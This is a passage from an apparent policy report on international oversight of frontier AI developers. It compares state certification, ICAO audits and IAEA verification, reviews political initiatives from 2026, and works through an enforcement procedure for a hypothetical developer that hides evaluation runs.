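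Ho and colleagues also describe organisations with other purposes, such as building scientific agreement on risks, spreading access to AI and running joint safety research. The one most like an international body that checks developers would set standards, help states apply them and possibly monitor compliance. They expect it to have trouble persuading states to take part and keeping its standards up to date. They leave open whether governments should create it from scratch or develop it from an existing organisation.

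### Certifying states instead of companies

Trager and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose a body that would never inspect a developer. Their scheme, jurisdictional certification, works like this:

1. States create an International AI Organization and agree on minimum standards for how a government should oversee civilian AI.
2. Each government writes the standards into national law, and its own regulator supervises the developers.
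3. The organisation audits the government's oversight.
4. If the government passes, its jurisdiction receives a certificate.
5. Certified states ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions. They can also stop exporting inputs such as specialised chips to those places.

States could make complying with the trade bans a condition of keeping a certificate. Otherwise, a state could get the benefits of membership while still trading with everyone else.

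Developer A's home state would have to show the auditors that its law requires the hacking test and that its staff can read the logs. The auditors could also pick a few past cases and check what the regulator did. If the regulator accepted "We tested this model before release" without asking for evidence, the state should fail the audit.

This scheme gets around the problem that a treaty can't directly bind a company. It also needs far fewer staff than an inspectorate, and Developer A wouldn't have to admit foreign officials. But the trade ban would be hard to apply to ordinary goods. A customs officer can't tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a car's brakes. Members could more easily restrict the models themselves, along with cloud services and chips.

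World trade law might permit such a ban. In 2001, the World Trade Organization let the United States keep a ban on shrimp from countries that didn't protect sea turtles, after Washington agreed to accept other countries' equivalent methods. The scheme also leaves out military AI, which might make it easier for the United States and China to join. But a developer could sell the same model to a bank and an army.

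### How aviation audits states

One model for the scheme is the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency that has run compulsory audits of states since 1999. Its auditors work through several hundred questions on subjects such as pilot licensing, aircraft safety and accident investigation. They check whether the state has the necessary laws and enough qualified inspectors, and whether the inspectors resolve the problems they find. The state's score is the percentage of satisfactory answers.

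At first, ICAO kept the full audit results confidential. In 2006, the heads of national aviation authorities agreed that states should consent to publication by March 2008, and that ICAO would name any that didn't. Almost all consented. The world average audit score rose from around 60% in the early 2010s to nearly 70% a decade later. This doesn't prove that the audits made flying safer, because aircraft and training improved over the same period.

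Thailand shows how an audit can lead to a penalty. In early 2015, ICAO found serious weaknesses in how the Thai regulator approved airlines. Thailand had 90 days to fix them, missed the deadline and received a public red flag in June. Japan and South Korea had already stopped Thai airlines from adding flights. In December, the United States downgraded Thailand's safety rating, which barred its airlines from opening new routes to the United States. Thailand set up a new regulator and re-examined its airlines, and ICAO removed the red flag in October 2017, but the United States didn't restore Thailand's safety rating until 2025.

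Governments already controlled which foreign airlines could land at their airports, and they used ICAO's findings to decide. ICAO itself didn't ban any flights. An AI body could work the same way if its members had laws like the EU's that let them restrict a foreign model.

A country can also score well in an audit and still have a serious failure of oversight. The United States scored about 91% in its 2007 audit. A decade later, its regulator approved the Boeing 737 MAX after leaving much of the safety assessment to Boeing's own employees. One of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and another in 2019, killing 346 people in total. An AI regulator would be similarly tempted to rely on Developer A's engineers, because they know more about the model than any official does.

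### How the IAEA judges a whole state

The IAEA checks whether states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. According to *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026), the agency uses each state's report of what it has, inspectors' own measurements, and material that analysts add from public sources, IAEA databases and other governments.

The accounting starts with an itemised list of all the nuclear material at a site. Suppose a plant begins the year with 100 kg, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg. It should have 110 kg left. If inspectors measure 109.2 kg, they have to decide whether measurement error could explain the missing 0.8 kg or whether someone might have taken it.

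The IAEA uses software that gathers new public information twice a day, including news reports, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts. The software tags each item by country and facility and predicts how relevant it is. Each analyst covers a group of countries and spends five minutes to an hour a day correcting the tags and discarding useless items.

Evaluators then look for contradictions between the streams. In 1992, North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. The IAEA's laboratory analysis of samples suggested several operations in different years, and American satellite images showed two probable waste sites that North Korea hadn't declared. Neither the samples nor the images could establish how much plutonium North Korea had, but together they gave the IAEA good reason to ask for access to the sites.

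The IAEA reaches a conclusion on each state about once a year. For most states, it can conclude only that the nuclear material they declared stayed in peaceful use. For a little over 70 states that have accepted wider inspections, it also concludes that it found no sign of undeclared material. The IAEA introduced these wider inspections in 1997 because its checks on Iraq's declared material had missed a secret weapons programme.

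An AI body could evaluate Developer A's home state in a similar way. Suppose the state declares 200,000 frontier AI chips, and inspectors count 200,000 at the declared sites, but shipping records suggest the country imported 230,000. The other 30,000 could have gone to universities or left the country again. But if they were H100s in one hidden data centre, they could finish a training run of 10^25 calculations in about ten days. The body could therefore ask the government where those chips went, even though the declaration and the inspection agreed.

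### Objections to an "IAEA for AI"

Krawec notes that critics of the nuclear comparison usually cite differences in technology, enforcement and the role of states. The technologies do differ. A simple nuclear weapon needs roughly 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, which takes a large plant to produce, while a thief could carry a model's weights on a few drives.

She responds by examining the agency's methods one at a time, setting aside whether to copy the whole agency. She assessed 24 methods, several of which don't depend on measuring nuclear material. She rates a public database of AI news, research and chip shipments as highly feasible, because researchers could build it without anyone's consent. Voluntary reports that go beyond a developer's legal duties get a medium rating. A full list of the hardware in each data centre gets a low rating, because it would need a central authority with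 the power to demand it.

These ratings support the critics more than they might seem to. The hardware list is the closest equivalent to the nuclear accounts at the centre of the IAEA's work, but it is also the hardest method for AI governance to adopt. A body with only the public database and voluntary reports might notice contradictions in what Developer A publishes, but it probably wouldn't find a test run that the company had hidden.

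The objection that companies rather than states build AI is weaker. Private companies also own many nuclear power stations, and IAEA inspectors visit those stations under agreements with national governments. Developer A's home state could likewise require the company to admit inspectors.

A more difficult problem is that the IAEA inspects some states less thoroughly than others. The five nuclear powers recognised under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which include the United States and China, accept safeguards voluntarily and choose which of their sites to offer for inspection. An AI agreement on the same terms would subject countries with weaker models to full inspections but let the United States and China, the two leading countries in AI, largely choose what inspectors see.

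The IAEA also depends on others to act. When North Korea refused access to the two sites in 1993, the agency's board reported it to the UN Security Council. The Council called on North Korea to comply but imposed no sanctions, and the country tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The United States and China can each veto the Council's decisions, so the Council would be unlikely to punish either country for protecting Developer A.

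Krawec recommends cross-checking public sources, voluntary disclosures and third-party findings, and basing a verification research programme in an existing organisation such as the OECD. She doesn't argue for or against an IAEA for AI, but acknowledges that verification needs formal benchmarks, which AI doesn't yet have. An inspectorate set up today would therefore have to write rules before it could enforce them.

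### Support for a new body

At the UN in New York on 21 September 2026, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched an appeal for stronger international oversight, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds.

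Leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries had signed by that day, along with European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. The countries included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France and Japan weren't on the Finnish list, which remained open to new signatories.

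According to Anews, Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA. WAM (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the Call and urged member states to explore the idea. But he can't create such an institution himself, and member states can promise to explore one without committing to fund it or admit its inspectors.

Some developers also want an international body. At the G7 summit in France in June 2026, Sam Altman asked for a forum that would set globally accepted testing standards, provide impartial analysis of capabilities and risks, and help states cooperate. Broadband Breakfast's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026) also quotes Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, who described the consensus at the meeting as "we need something". Altman's list doesn't include inspections or penalties. Such a forum could help write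 the rule on cyber testing, but it would have no way to respond if Developer A broke it.

The US government has opposed new institutions. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 1 September a White House official said the US would press other G20 members not to set up new AI oversight bodies. The US hosts the next G20 summit in Miami in mid-December 2026.

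### British plans for the 2027 G20

The United Kingdom takes over the G20 presidency after the Miami summit. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that he wanted the G20 to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four principles: human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public benefit. UK AISI is due to publish proposed international standards before the Miami summit, and Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries.

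The G20 includes both the United States and China, unlike the G7 and the International Network. But it works by consensus, so either country could block an agreement. G20 leaders won't meet in Manchester until 27–28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that Burnham accepts that the world can't wait that long to act.

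Progress in Miami seems unlikely. A Politico analysis, summarised in Greek by Enikos, reported that the organisers didn't plan a separate session on AI and that detailed talks would probably start in 2027. Some British officials expect companies to first follow technical standards that they largely police themselves. States would later try to negotiate formal regulation, which the United States, China or both would probably resist. That regulation would need to include a way to check developers' claims, or the Compact could end up with the same weaknesses as the Paris Call.

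### The US–China dialogue

The US government is more willing to deal with China directly. In September 2026, the two governments agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that the two governments had agreed on a direct channel for warning each other about serious incidents.

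Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. In a more general Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer communication on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control. Neither account describes a way for either side to check whether the other keeps its word.

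The two countries are also in a dispute over chips. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China objected. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the leaders promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough.

A private channel between rivals can still resolve a suspected breach, although it may take years. In 1983, the United States spotted a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk and complained that its location broke their treaty on missile defence. The Soviet government denied this until 1989, when it admitted the breach and agreed to dismantle the radar. The denial was hard to sustain because both sides could see the building from space, whereas a hidden test run at Developer A would leave no such evidence.

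An arrangement between the two governments could also leave everyone else uninformed. If Developer A's model attacked a hospital in Kenya, the US government might warn the Chinese government and no one else.

### Steps after a finding

Suppose Developer A releases a new model and reports that the model succeeded in 78 of 400 hacking attempts, or 19.5%. This is just under the 20% limit, so the company doesn't have an outsider test its safeguards. Developer A claims to have run the test only once, but in May one of its engineers reveals four other runs of 400 attempts, all above the limit. Together, the five runs contain 440 successes in 2,000 attempts, or 22%.

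The international body needs a procedure that gives Developer A a fair chance to respond but doesn't let it delay indefinitely. The time limits below are suggestions.

| Step | What happens | Time allowed | How the case can end here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | The body asks for the logs of the four runs, without revealing its source | 7 days | The logs disprove the allegation |
| Right of reply | Developer A reads a draft finding, corrects errors and marks real secrets | 14 days | The reply gives a good explanation |
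| Correction | Developer A adds safeguards, and an outside firm tests them | 30 days | The safeguards pass |
| Publication | The body publishes its finding with the company's reply | Day 51 | Developer A corrects the problem under public pressure |
| Loss of certificate | The body withdraws its certificate from whoever holds it, which may be a company or a state | After a decision by independent experts | The holder passes a new audit |
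| Market restriction | Member states limit sales of the model | Until the breach ends | Developer A meets the standard |

The amount of proof should rise with the penalty. A credible statement from one engineer is enough for a query, because answering it takes Developer A very little work. Before the body publishes a finding, it should have the logs or an unexplained refusal to provide them. A market restriction could cost the company billions, so Developer A should be able to appeal to people who didn't take part in the original decision.

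A company that corrects the problem on time should avoid the later penalties, but the body should still publish a short record of the breach. Otherwise, Developer A could hide its bad runs every time, knowing that the body would at worst privately ask it to add the safeguards it should have had at launch.

Fifty-one days may be too long if the model is already helping criminals. With an annual turnover of $20 billion, Developer A would take in about $2.8 billion during that time, some of it from the new model. In urgent cases, the body should warn governments on the first day. A regulator with emergency powers, such as the European Commission, could then restrict the model while the body hears the company's side.

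### Developer A under a voluntary secretariat

Suppose the International Network has a secretariat of 30 people, and Developer A has promised to answer its questions. The secretariat sends its query on 1 June. Developer A replies that the four extra runs were trials with faulty software and so didn't count.

That could be true. To find out, the secretariat needs the logs, but Developer A says they contain trade secrets. The secretariat can offer to read them on the company's own computers, or ask the home state's AI institute to read them. If the company refuses and the institute has no legal power to demand access, the secretariat can't complete the check.

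It could still publish on 22 July that Developer A had declined to support its explanation. But the home state is a member of the Network and may object to a report that embarrasses one of its largest companies. If the members decide by consensus, that objection would block the report. To prevent this, they could agree in advance that the secretariat publishes its findings unless most members vote against publication.

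The remaining steps would have little force. The secretariat has no power over sales. It could remove Developer A from a list of participants, much as the OECD can already do, but most customers would never notice. Its finding could still help the EU's AI Office, which could demand the same logs and fine the company for withholding them. A voluntary secretariat would therefore work better with a standing agreement to pass such cases to regulators.

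### Developer A under a body that certifies states

A certifying body would send its query to Developer A's home state. If that state deserves its certificate, its regulator can compel the company to produce the logs, so the refusal that stopped the secretariat's inquiry wouldn't stop this one. The regulator would find the hidden runs, order a test of the safeguards and fine the company. The state would keep its certificate because its system worked, even though a developer cheated.

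The regulator may do nothing, perhaps because Developer A is an important employer or supplies the army. The certifying body must then show that the state's oversight is inadequate, and one neglected case may not prove it. The body would have to examine other cases, give the government time to respond and possibly wait another 90 days for improvements, as ICAO did with Thailand, and Developer A could sell its model in the meantime.

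Withdrawing the certificate would be harder still. It would penalise every developer in the country, including those that had followed the rules. If the home state were the United States, members would have to restrict products from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft that their own hospitals and banks use every day. The US government could respond with tariffs or cut off chip exports. Thailand needed foreign airports more than other countries needed its airlines, but most states need American AI at least as much as American developers need their markets. The case would probably stall at this step, even if the evidence were strong.

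Members would have a better chance if they could restrict one model without withdrawing the whole country's certificate. The EU's list of banned airlines covers every airline from some countries and only particular airlines from others. Governments have also acted against a single product from a powerful state. After the second 737 MAX crash, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019 and the EU followed the next day, while the American regulator still considered it safe. The United States grounded it on 13 March.

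If member states accounted for 40% of Developer A's sales, and the new model for half of those, a ban on that model could cost the developer up to $4 billion a year. To act before the model did any harm, governments would have to trust the body's interpretation of 2,000 hacking attempts, whereas they grounded the 737 MAX after two crashes that everyone could see.
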